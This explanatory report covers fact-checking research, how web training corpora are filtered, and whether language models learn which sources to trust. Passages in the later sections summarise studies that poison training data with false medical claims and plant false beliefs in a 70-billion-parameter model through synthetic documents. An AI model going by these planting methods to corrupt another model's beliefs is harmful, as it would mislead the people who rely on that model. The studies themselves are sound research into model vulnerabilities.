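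The students did best on fake news, where 44% earned full marks, compared with 24% on science and medical claims and 14% on material from interest groups. Of the students in the programme, 39% did not earn full marks on any problem. Students' trust in Wikipedia did not change significantly, although the programme had told them to use it. Students' reports of their own habits were a poor guide to what they did. Before the course, they reported checking sources between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% had read laterally and reached the right verdict on at least one problem.

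Brodsky and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted, and it may not have. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports significant gains from a randomised trial across an urban school district. But *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults, found only small gains in discernment, some of them indistinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the untrained one, and the trained groups were no longer detectably ahead.

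People also have to want to check. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 5,387 people rated whether the claims in simulated Facebook posts were scientifically valid. Some first saw a pop-up with fact-checkers' tips, and some could earn a bonus for a correct answer. Both the tips and the bonus led more people to use fact-checkers' techniques. The bonus made people more accurate overall, whereas the tips helped only when the source was unknown, perhaps because people who already have an opinion of a source learn less by looking it up. *Moving Beyond Willpower*, a 2026 critique aimed at academic librarians, criticizes all such methods for depending on willpower at the moment of reading.

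### When searching makes things worse

Telling people to search without teaching them how can make them more likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles that professional fact-checkers had also rated. In the first, encouraging people to search online raised the probability that they would call a false or misleading article true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged the same article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false or misleading. The effect was similar for articles about COVID-19 and for searches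 made months after publication, when there had been time for fact-checks to appear.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. So people who searched became more likely to believe articles in general, but at most slightly better at telling true ones from false ones.

Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics for which a search engine finds little except low-quality pages. Unreliable outlets often reuse one another's stories and repeat distinctive phrases, while reliable outlets may never cover the subject. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Compared with people who did not search, those whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites were more likely to believe false articles, while those who saw only very reliable sites were not.

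Search terms made a big difference to the results. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. (Leaving out the original article, the figures were 57% and 18%.) One article warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with both words did.

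This explanation is plausible but not proven, since people chose their own search terms and those who got poor results may already have differed from the rest. The fact-checkers also often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with firmer agreement, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

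The experiments also did not test full training in lateral reading. A fact-checker would probably look up the outlet and skip results that repeat its story, while someone who pastes in a headline is likely to find more versions of the same story. The German trial taught people a method for searching for specific claims and found no evidence that it backfired.

### A technical claim with only copies

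The cost of fixing bugs looks very much like a data void. A developer who searches for the fifteenfold figure and IBM's name is using the words of the people who copied the claim, just as readers did with "engineered famine". Even a more general search brings up many copies, so Caulfield's advice to find better coverage can mislead a reader who counts each copy as confirmation.

Investigating the source still helps a little. A reader can learn in a minute that Saini's page belongs to a security vendor, which is enough reason to treat its claims as weak evidence. But lateral reading worked on the wage website because reporters had already investigated the people behind it. Few reporters are likely to have looked into a software vendor's statistics, and knowing the vendor's motive doesn't establish how much bugs cost.

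Tracing the claim is much more useful here, because it leads from the copies back to a single source with no known data behind it. This can take far longer than a fact-checker's two minutes, as it did for Bossavit. In the lawsuit task, one historian spent nearly three minutes on the original court brief and made no progress, because it contained nothing about who was paying. The evidence for a technical claim should usually be in the original document, so his instinct to read the original would have been more useful there.

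Searching for studies of how repair effort changes with delay, without the figure or the IBM name, should also help, because it is more likely to turn up work such as the 171-project study by Menzies and colleagues. The reader then has to decide how far its results apply to other kinds of project, which takes some knowledge of the field that lateral reading can't supply.

Some technical claims can be judged without investigating the source. Wineburg and McGrew cite research in which mathematicians deliberately ignored who had written a paper, since the name "would only be a distraction" from following the argument. Anyone with the training can check a proof line by line, but a bare ratio gives even an expert nothing to check. So if the search finds only copies of the ratio and no data behind it, belief should stay at about the level set by one vendor's word, which was 12% in the earlier example.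 It should perhaps fall a little lower, because a real study would probably have been easier to find.

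## Do filters on training data select for truth?

Most filters on training data select for text that is clean, educational or similar to a collection the developers already like. Few published filters try to measure accuracy, though they may favour true claims a little by accident. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which web pages enter a training corpus, so it is a developer's first chance to keep an unsupported claim, such as Saini's fifteenfold figure, out of a model's training data.

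### From web crawl to corpus

Companies often keep their filters secret, so the best descriptions come from open projects. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, document how they built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They started with 96 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive that began in 2007, and went through these steps:

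1. A program extracts the main text of each page and discards code, menus and other boilerplate.
2. Simple rules remove pages on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that don't look like English and pages that repeat themselves a lot. About 36 trillion tokens remained at this point.
3. Deduplication removes all but one of any group of near-identical pages, which left 20 trillion.
4. More rules remove pages that look badly formed. A page goes if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if it contains a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.
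5. For a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, a classifier scores every remaining page for educational value, and only pages above a threshold stay.

To choose between versions of each step, Penedo and colleagues trained small, identical models on different versions of the data and compared their scores on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For example, they found the thresholds for punctuation and short lines by searching through more than 50 statistics about pages, and kept them because models trained on the remaining text scored higher.

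Rules like these account for much of what filtering removes. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a recent open model, reports that they reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. None of the rules concerns what a page claims, so a page like Saini's, written in full English sentences, would probably pass them all.

Deduplication might seem to help with claims that spread by copying, but it catches only copies that are nearly word for word. The program in FineWeb compares the five-word sequences in two pages. Let s be the number of sequences that both pages contain, divided by the number that appear in either. The program computes 112 short fingerprints for each page, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. Each fingerprint matches with probability s, so

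P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program counts two pages as duplicates 77% of the time when s = 0.75, but only 5% of the time when s = 0.5. A blog post that repeats the fifteenfold figure in different words might have s = 0.1 with its source, so the program would almost never count the two as duplicates.

It also compares pages only within one snapshot, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in the corpus many times. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots. In one snapshot from 2013, this deleted 90% of the text, and the remaining 10% was worse for training than the deleted text, with more adverts and lists of keywords.

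### What the classifiers look for

OpenAI used an early and influential classifier to select web text for GPT-3 in 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. The classifier learns to tell reference text from random web pages by the words they contain. The reference text consists of books, Wikipedia and pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. A page scores well if its wording resembles the reference text.

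FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores pages for educational value instead. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3, a total of 1.3 trillion tokens.

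Llama 3 awarded the points one at a time. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints the instructions and reuses them for other languages. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertising is mixed in. It earns a second for addressing educational matters, even if it is superficial or badly organised, and a third for being suitable for educational use and introducing key concepts from school curricula. The fifth is for outstanding value in teaching primary or grade school. None of these criteria requires the information to be correct, although a scorer that spotted an error might reasonably judge the page unsuitable for educational use.

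Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) trained a classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from a collection of instructions with answers, and the rest from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, they took the answer with the most votes, or the longest one if there was a tie. The classifier uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. They kept the 10% of pages it scored highest. Models trained on these pages averaged 41.0 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 37.5 for models trained on pages that resembled GPT-3's reference text.

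Votes carry some information about accuracy, since knowledgeable readers can vote down an error. But most people who come to a forum for simple explanations don't know the subject, and the experiments on equations and brain scans suggest that such readers are the most likely to reward an answer for how it sounds.

These classifiers also have apparently unintended side effects. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a DataComp-LM-type classifier gave almost no chance of being good. Many were well written and informative, including news articles. The classifier probably scored them low because its examples of good text were all questions with answers, so it had learned to mark down other formats.

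Newer open corpora mostly reuse or extend these targets. The training run *OPEN-1B* (2026) takes about 80% of its data from the web and relies on the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu filters. A German corpus described in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) scores pages for coherence, information value and educational quality. *MiniCPM4* (2025) chooses examples for its classifier by testing whether a model improves when trained on them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects pages that resemble the benchmark questions. *FLUX* (2026) presents a pipeline whose main claimed advantages are a higher benchmark score and more text left after filtering.

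*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses a classifier to separate informative pages from generic or promotional ones, which might filter out some vendors' pages. But the classifier is designed to identify what its developers call conceptual usefulness, and a false explanation can look as useful as a true one.

One recent pipeline does explicitly select for accuracy. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the Chinese retailer JD.com fine-tuned language models to score every web page on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, grammar, coherence and density of information, and kept pages with a high combined score. This could remove claims that contradict common knowledge. But a model that reads only the page can check it only against what the model learned in training, which came largely from the web. It can't detect that the IBM study is missing. Because the scores are combined,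 good grammar may also make up for doubtful facts.

Developers don't check claims individually partly because it would take too much computation. Scoring FineWeb with a small classifier took 6,000 hours on high-end processors, and looking up each claim would take far more. Checking individual claims is feasible for small datasets. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a procedure that removes incorrect claims from documents and builds a fine-tuning set from the rest. This works best for subjects with a trusted reference, and there isn't one for the cost of late bugs.

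Choosing filters by benchmark scores does create some indirect pressure towards truth. FineWeb-Edu raised a small model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%. A filter that threw away correct science and kept nonsense would be unlikely to produce these gains. However, the pressure applies only to subjects with settled answers that appear in exams, so the score doesn't depend on whether the corpus has the right ratio for late bugs.

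### A polished falsehood and a terse correction

Suppose a website has a 900-word explainer titled "Why doubling your processor cores halves your waiting time". It defines a core, compares two cores to two cooks sharing a kitchen, and concludes that any program will finish in half the time with twice as many cores. This is false, because most programs have some steps that must happen in order. Someone on a forum replies to the same claim: "Not true. If half the work can't be split up, a second core only saves a quarter of the time." The reply is correct, because the half that can't be split takes as long as before and the other half takes half as long, so the total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the original time.

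FineWeb-Edu's first three criteria would probably treat them like this:

| Criterion | Explainer (false) | Reply (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Some basic information on an educational topic | 1 | 1 |
| Addresses matters pertinent to education, even superficially | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Suits educational use and introduces key concepts | 1 | 0 |
| Total so far | 3, so it stays | 1 or 2, so it goes |

Llama 3 might detect the error and withhold the third point. The smaller model that scores the full corpus is much less likely to detect it, because it has only about 110 million parameters and was trained to reproduce scores for school-level teaching material.

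The explainer would probably score well under DataComp-LM's filter, because its tone and its comparison with cooks resemble a popular answer on the explanation forum. The reply's score is harder to guess, since it does at least answer a question. A classifier would often see the whole thread on one page, so a short reply could pass because the rest of the thread is good. But comments are filtered separately in some corpora. The corpus in *Dolma* (2024) leaves out Reddit comments with fewer than 500 characters, however many votes they have, and the reply has 93.

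The example is invented, but an experiment supports the idea that presentation affects the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on which of three classifiers scored them, between 5% and just over 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or less to one high enough to get them into the corpus. The increase appeared in all 26 subject areas that they tested with FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

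Some of this increase may be deserved, since a well-organised page is easier to learn from and the rewriting model may have altered some of the content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the Llama model's. The gap is probably smaller on typical pages, because the researchers picked pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

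### Do falsehoods get through?

In the most direct test, Gururangan and colleagues used their copy of GPT-3's filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value implies that the share of articles above any given score differed by only about two percentage points between the groups. Unreliable outlets also print many true stories, so some overlap is expected, but a filter that selected for truth should have shown a clear difference. This filter is old, and one that looks for educational value could do better or worse on the same articles.

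Even rare false claims may do harm. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*), Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, and found that even a small amount could produce models that put patients at risk. The false text went straight into the dataset, so the study doesn't measure how often filters would miss it. But if small amounts matter, a filter that removed most medical misinformation might still not be good enough.

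On settled questions, true pages seem to far outnumber false ones. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy, the figures were 2.03 and 0.14. So even without a filter for accuracy, the web gives a model fairly good evidence about textbook facts. Counting pages this way would be misleading for the cost of bugs, where dozens of pages support a figure that none of them measured.

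### Scoring sources by their facts

Google researchers have built a method for ranking web sources by accuracy, though not for filtering training data. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) define a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. Earlier measures of quality relied mostly on links, which track popularity. Dong and colleagues point out that gossip sites often rank highly by links but are not reliable.

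The method first extracts simple facts from pages, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. It then estimates which facts are correct and which sources are accurate. Each estimate depends on the other, because a source is accurate if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if accurate sources state it. The method therefore starts with a guess about each source's accuracy, uses this to estimate which facts are correct, uses these to re-estimate the sources, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

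A small example has three websites, P, Q and R, and three facts that each have one true and one false value. P and Q agree on the first two facts, and R contradicts them. P and R disagree on the third fact, and Q gives no value for it. Every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8.

For each of the first two facts, the probability of the sites giving these answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if P and Q are right, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if R is right. With no other reason to prefer either value, the chance that P and Q are right is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 80%. The third fact is a tie, at 50%.

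Each site's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it gave:

- P: (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.7
- Q: (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8
- R: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.3

The tie now breaks, because the chance that P is right about the third fact is 0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 84%. After another round, the accuracies are about 0.92, 0.96 and 0.08. R has lost its credibility on the third fact because it was wrong about two facts that others could check. In effect, the method works out track records without anyone having to look them up. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts.

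Dong and colleagues applied a fuller version, which also models mistakes in extraction, to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Extraction mistakes are far more common than mistakes on the pages, and if they were ignored, a site could get a bad score because a program had misread it.

This method is a poor fit for new technical claims. It depends on many sources giving values for the same fact. If a site's claims appear nowhere else, each gets a probability equal to the site's accuracy. The average of those probabilities is the same number, so the site stays at 0.8. The method also handles only attributes already defined in a database, such as nationality or date of birth, and assumes that each has a single true value. "How much more a late bug costs" is not one of those attributes, and the right answer differs between a small NASA defect and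 a large project at Toshiba.

Copying causes the worst trouble, because Dong and colleagues assume that sources are independent. Suppose five blogs repeat the fifteenfold figure and one careful site gives a different one. If every site has an accuracy of 0.8 and there are two possible values, each blog multiplies the odds by 4 and the careful site divides them by 4, so the odds for the blogs' figure are 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1. The next round then raises the blogs' estimated accuracy and lowers the careful site's. Dong and colleagues note that researchers had found ways to detect copying, but nobody had made them work for billions of sources.

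A developer could still use such scores for sites with many checkable facts, and weigh a site's new claims by its record. How well that would work depends on whether a site that is accurate on one subject is also accurate on others. A software vendor may get every release date right and still publish a ratio that no study supports.

### Should developers remove bad text or keep it?

The case for strict filtering rests on benchmark results. Li and colleagues used DataComp-LM to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of a Llama 3 model that took 6.6 times as much computing to train. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu needed little more than a tenth as much text to match the final MMLU score of a model trained on another open corpus. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefit of filtering classifiers mainly to the bad text they remove. Resemblance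 to the reference text seems to matter less, and in some cases models did better on the filtered web pages than on the reference text.

The filtering that produces these gains also skews the text the model is trained on. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small (a doubling of local house prices went with one extra percentage point), and together they explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made more difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

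School newspapers provide little evidence about dialect, but models trained on FineWeb predicted tweets in African American English better than models trained on FineWeb-Edu did. The educational classifier used to create FineWeb-Edu also reduced the share of text about business, law, entertainment and travel. Technical writing fared better than the classifier's instructions would suggest, since models trained on FineWeb-Edu better predicted research papers and computer code.

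A second argument against removal is that a model must be trained on bad text to recognise it. A model trained without vendors' blogs cannot learn that vendors often print the fifteenfold figure, and it will encounter such blogs as soon as it searches the web. The best evidence for this argument concerns toxic text, a different kind of bad text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on varying proportions of it. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. This led to a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

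Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. They took a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1%. Small models did best on filtered text. But once models had at least 330 million parameters and had gone over the data enough times, they did best on the unfiltered sample. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

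So far this is mostly a prediction. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl in this way would become worthwhile at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They also mainly measured how well models predict text. A model could do well on that measure by learning which kinds of page contain which falsehoods, without this affecting what it tells a user.

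Mohri and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why large models tolerate junk. They prove that a large enough system can learn good and bad data side by side without interference, provided that it can tell from the input which is which. Shuffled words and most toxic text meet this condition, but a false explainer about processor cores may not, because it uses almost the same words as a true one. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, and they expect a model often trained on text saying that the capital of France is Copenhagen to learn that it is. To train on such text without learning its false claims, a model would need some other sign of its source, such as the page's address.

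## Do models learn in training which sources to believe?

Language models can learn in training to believe one source more than another, but the clearest evidence comes from small experiments with artificial labels. When other researchers used realistic documents, naming credible institutions in them made little difference to how firmly a model believed false claims. It is still unclear whether a model trained on ordinary web text gives less weight to a vendor's blog than to a careful study.

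There is some reason to expect models to learn which sources to believe. Facts in a Wikipedia article are likely to turn up on other pages, so learning them helps a model predict those pages. A post on 4chan, an anonymous forum, is less useful for this. A model that learned more from Wikipedia than from 4chan should therefore have a lower training loss, although no step in training checks how accurate a source has been.

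### Learning to trust a random tag

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model could learn in training which sources are reliable. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people whose names had been replaced with random aliases. Separate statements linked each alias to a person. Each of these statements began with one of two random six-letter tags, one used only for true statements and the other only for false ones.

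Suppose the reliable tag is "qwerty" and the unreliable one is "mbvcxz". In the first stage of training, the model might see "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. Other documents contain a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen". The model might also see "mbvcxz abc Socrates", but the answers about abc are all wrong for Socrates (for example, that abc lived in the UK). Each tag was used for about 1,000 people, with five training questions per person. The tags had no prior meaning, so the model could learn which one was reliable only by connecting the statements with the answers.

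In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new people, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "mbvcxz qwe Curie". This time there were no questions, so nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well. The researchers then asked it six questions about each new person, such as when they were born and what they did. Every new statement counted as true, including those with the unreliable tag. The model still answered more questions correctly about the people whose statements had the reliable tag.

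Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how much the model learned from each tag in the second, and this happened through ordinary training without an algorithm designed to produce it. They describe the difference as small but significant, based on 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases. The difference was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, although it got fewer of those questions right overall.

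The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Some of this increase may come from more factual knowledge rather than better assessment of sources, since a model can't identify the Socrates statement as false without information about where Socrates lived. The effect also appeared in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on statements about numbers. The results for T5, which has a different architecture, were hard to interpret.

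The second stage also included statements with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model unexpectedly did better with this unknown tag than with the tag that had always been right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they trained on both stages' data at once, the model did better with the reliable tag, so the anomaly may depend on the order of training. If the same thing happened with real sources, a model could believe a new website more than one with a perfect record.

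Trust in a tag could also override better evidence. In another version of the experiment, each tag was only mostly reliable or mostly unreliable. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model was more likely to accept a false statement with the good tag than a true statement with the bad one, even though its training data included answers that contradicted the false statement. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, the model had become vigilant about the source at the expense of the content.

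In an earlier experiment with named sources, described in *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description with no outlet attached, which matched one of the two. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

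| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Following TechNews nearly every time is sensible even when it is right only 75% of the time, because the other outlet is then right only 25% of the time. A well-calibrated model would have been about 75% sure, but the test doesn't measure how sure the model was. The model also only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to behave like the chatbot the more reliable outlet had described, early results were inconclusive.

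### How a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on gradients. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing which changes would raise the penalty on that example fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If a model takes a step of size η to learn a statement, its penalty on a related question changes by approximately

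−η × (g_statement · g_question)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the step is 0.1. If the statement's gradient is (1, 0) and the question's is (0.5, 0.5), the product is 0.5 and the penalty on the question falls by 0.05. If the question's gradient is (0, 1), the product is 0 and learning the statement does not improve the answer. So a model can learn to repeat two statements equally well but use only one of them.

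The researchers measured the angle between these gradients during the first stage, before the model had trained on any statements about the new people. The gradients of statements and their questions already pointed in more similar directions when the statements had the reliable tag. The distance between the gradients didn't show the same pattern, probably because the gradients were also larger under that tag. The first stage therefore seems to have prepared the model to learn facts in a more usable form from statements with the reliable tag than from those with the other tag.

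It is less clear why the first stage does this. Earlier research suggests that training on small batches of examples favours parameters for which different examples have similar gradients. The effect did weaken as the batches grew, and almost disappeared when the model trained on all the data at once. But larger batches also made the model worse at every part of the task, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

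Alternatively, the model might store everything it reads and look up only statements tagged reliable when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict an alias's tag from the model's internal activity during a question. In the main version of the experiment, the classifier did no better than chance, so the model probably wasn't checking the tag as it answered. A model with this kind of learned trust might therefore be unable to tell a user which source made it doubt a claim.

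The tag's position also mattered. The effect was weak or absent in most tests when the tag came at the end of the statement. A web page that names its author only at the bottom might pose the same problem.

### Credible names that made no difference

Slocum and colleagues provide the contrary evidence. They planted false claims in a 70-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that resembled news articles, academic papers and textbooks. These documents are much closer to web text than a random tag and an alias are.

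They measured belief in three ways. The first was whether the model used a claim in tasks where it mattered only indirectly. For example, a model that believed cakes bake at 450°F should change its safety advice for commercial kitchens and its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and ambiguous answers didn't count. They also tested whether the belief survived pressure, such as the debate described in an earlier section. Having a model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not reliably weaken its false beliefs.

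For their last measure, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes as it reads. The probes mostly classified the planted false claims as true and the original truths as false. A stricter probe, trained with planted claims among its examples, picked out most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

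Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. For less plausible claims and on harder tests, it kept rising up to the full 40,000 documents. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how successfully a claim could be planted, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports similar trouble in planting implausible claims. Some claims are therefore harder to plant because of their content, but this gives little protection against a figure like the fifteenfold cost of late bugs, which does not contradict any basic knowledge.

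To test the role of the source, Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise the documents in four ways:

- One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions.
- Another used believable but fictional ones.
- A third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility.
- The last replaced technical language with everyday language.

The first three versions produced about the same level of belief. The version in everyday language produced less belief on some tests, especially one that gave the model detailed and highly technical accounts. This could mean that the model trusts technical writing more. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and a model trained on everyday language may have been less prepared for a technical test.

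The documents' appearance also mattered little in a separate comparison, in which Slocum and colleagues started with poor drafts, some of which still had placeholders where names should have been. Making these drafts more consistent with the false story, or having them state it more directly, raised belief considerably. Making them more realistic did much less, although a human reader would probably distrust a report with a placeholder for a name.

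### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is probably that the training data showed how reliable the random tags were, but not how reliable the institutions were. By the end of the first stage, Krasheninnikov's model had trained on about 5,000 answers that agreed with the reliable tag's statements and about 5,000 that disagreed with the unreliable tag's. In the synthetic documents, every institution supported the same false claim, and nothing showed that one was right more often than another. The model could use only what it had learned about the institutions' reputations in pretraining, and it may have learned nothing about them or not applied what it learned.

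The number of documents could also have hidden an effect. In the first section's example, one vendor's blog raised a reader's belief only from 10% to 12%, compared with 47% for a careful source. But if she treats forty blogs as independent, the odds become 1.25⁴⁰ / 9, or about 840 to 1, and her belief passes 99.8%. Forty careful sources could hardly raise it further. With 40,000 documents, the difference between good and bad sources might disappear in the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because everyday language did lower belief on some tests, so there was room for credible names to change it too. Repeating the comparison with about 2,000 documents, when belief is only starting to form, would be more informative.

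The cues also differed in form. A tag was the same string at the start of every statement, whereas an institution's name varied between documents and could appear anywhere in a 500-token document. The synthetic documents also all began with an identical marker, which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. The model might have treated everything after that marker as coming from one source, whatever names the text contained.

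The model may have been partly right to ignore the names, because a document that mentions IBM is not necessarily from IBM, as Saini's page shows. A careful reader would want some evidence of the connection before giving the name much weight. But she would also be more suspicious of a document whose impressive affiliations she couldn't confirm, and there is no sign that the model gave such documents less weight.

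Writing style may be a more useful cue for a model than a name, since it runs through every sentence. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, each presented in five biographies written in its own style. The researchers then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 63.9% of the time and to the social media version 60.7% of the time. It also preferred correctly spelled biographies to badly spelled ones 59.5% of the time. It preferred newspapers and scientific reports about equally often when the two were compared.

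These preferences were modest (50% would mean no preference) and varied a lot between types of fact. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 80% of the time for birth dates but only 55% for employers. Asking questions in the style of a novel made little difference, so the model wasn't just favouring whichever style matched the question. Larger models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly.

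Li and colleagues propose that models prefer features that were associated with agreement earlier in training. To test this, they added invented newspaper names to the start of some biographies and varied how many other biographies supported each newspaper's facts. With equal support, the model had almost no preference. When one group of newspapers agreed with most of the other data, the model learned to prefer that group, even on people for whom there was no other evidence.

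This would explain both main results fairly well. The tags predicted which statements would agree with other data, but the institutions in the synthetic documents did not. Technical language may have kept some influence because technical pages in the pretraining data tend to agree with one another more than casual ones do.

However, sources can agree and still be wrong. If a model learns to trust sources because they agree, copying could mislead it, as it could the scoring method of Dong and colleagues. The model might then favour vendors' blogs that copy one another over a study that contradicts them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise warn that widespread misconceptions could lead models to trust the wrong sources.

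### Putting the address before the page

If a model needs a consistent cue to a document's source, developers can supply the page's address, which most web corpora already record but standard pretraining discards. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The model had to predict only the text after the address. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out, because a model that always had them in training did much worse when tested without them.

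The 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with addresses on 160 billion tokens of text averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without them. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, adding addresses raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5. But training the ordinary model on the extra text raised it to 37.8, so most of this gain could come from more efficient training rather than better judgement about sources.

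The model did learn something about particular websites. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before test questions. On one set of common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 53.6% with 4chan's address, and 54.7% with no address. It had apparently learned that text on 4chan contains more wrong answers, or at least fewer answers that would be marked correct on a quiz.

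A model that judges sources well should learn this kind of fact about them, but it may not affect what the model tells a user who mentions no website. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved the model's answers. The words in an address, which the website's owner chooses, can evidently work as a credibility cue.

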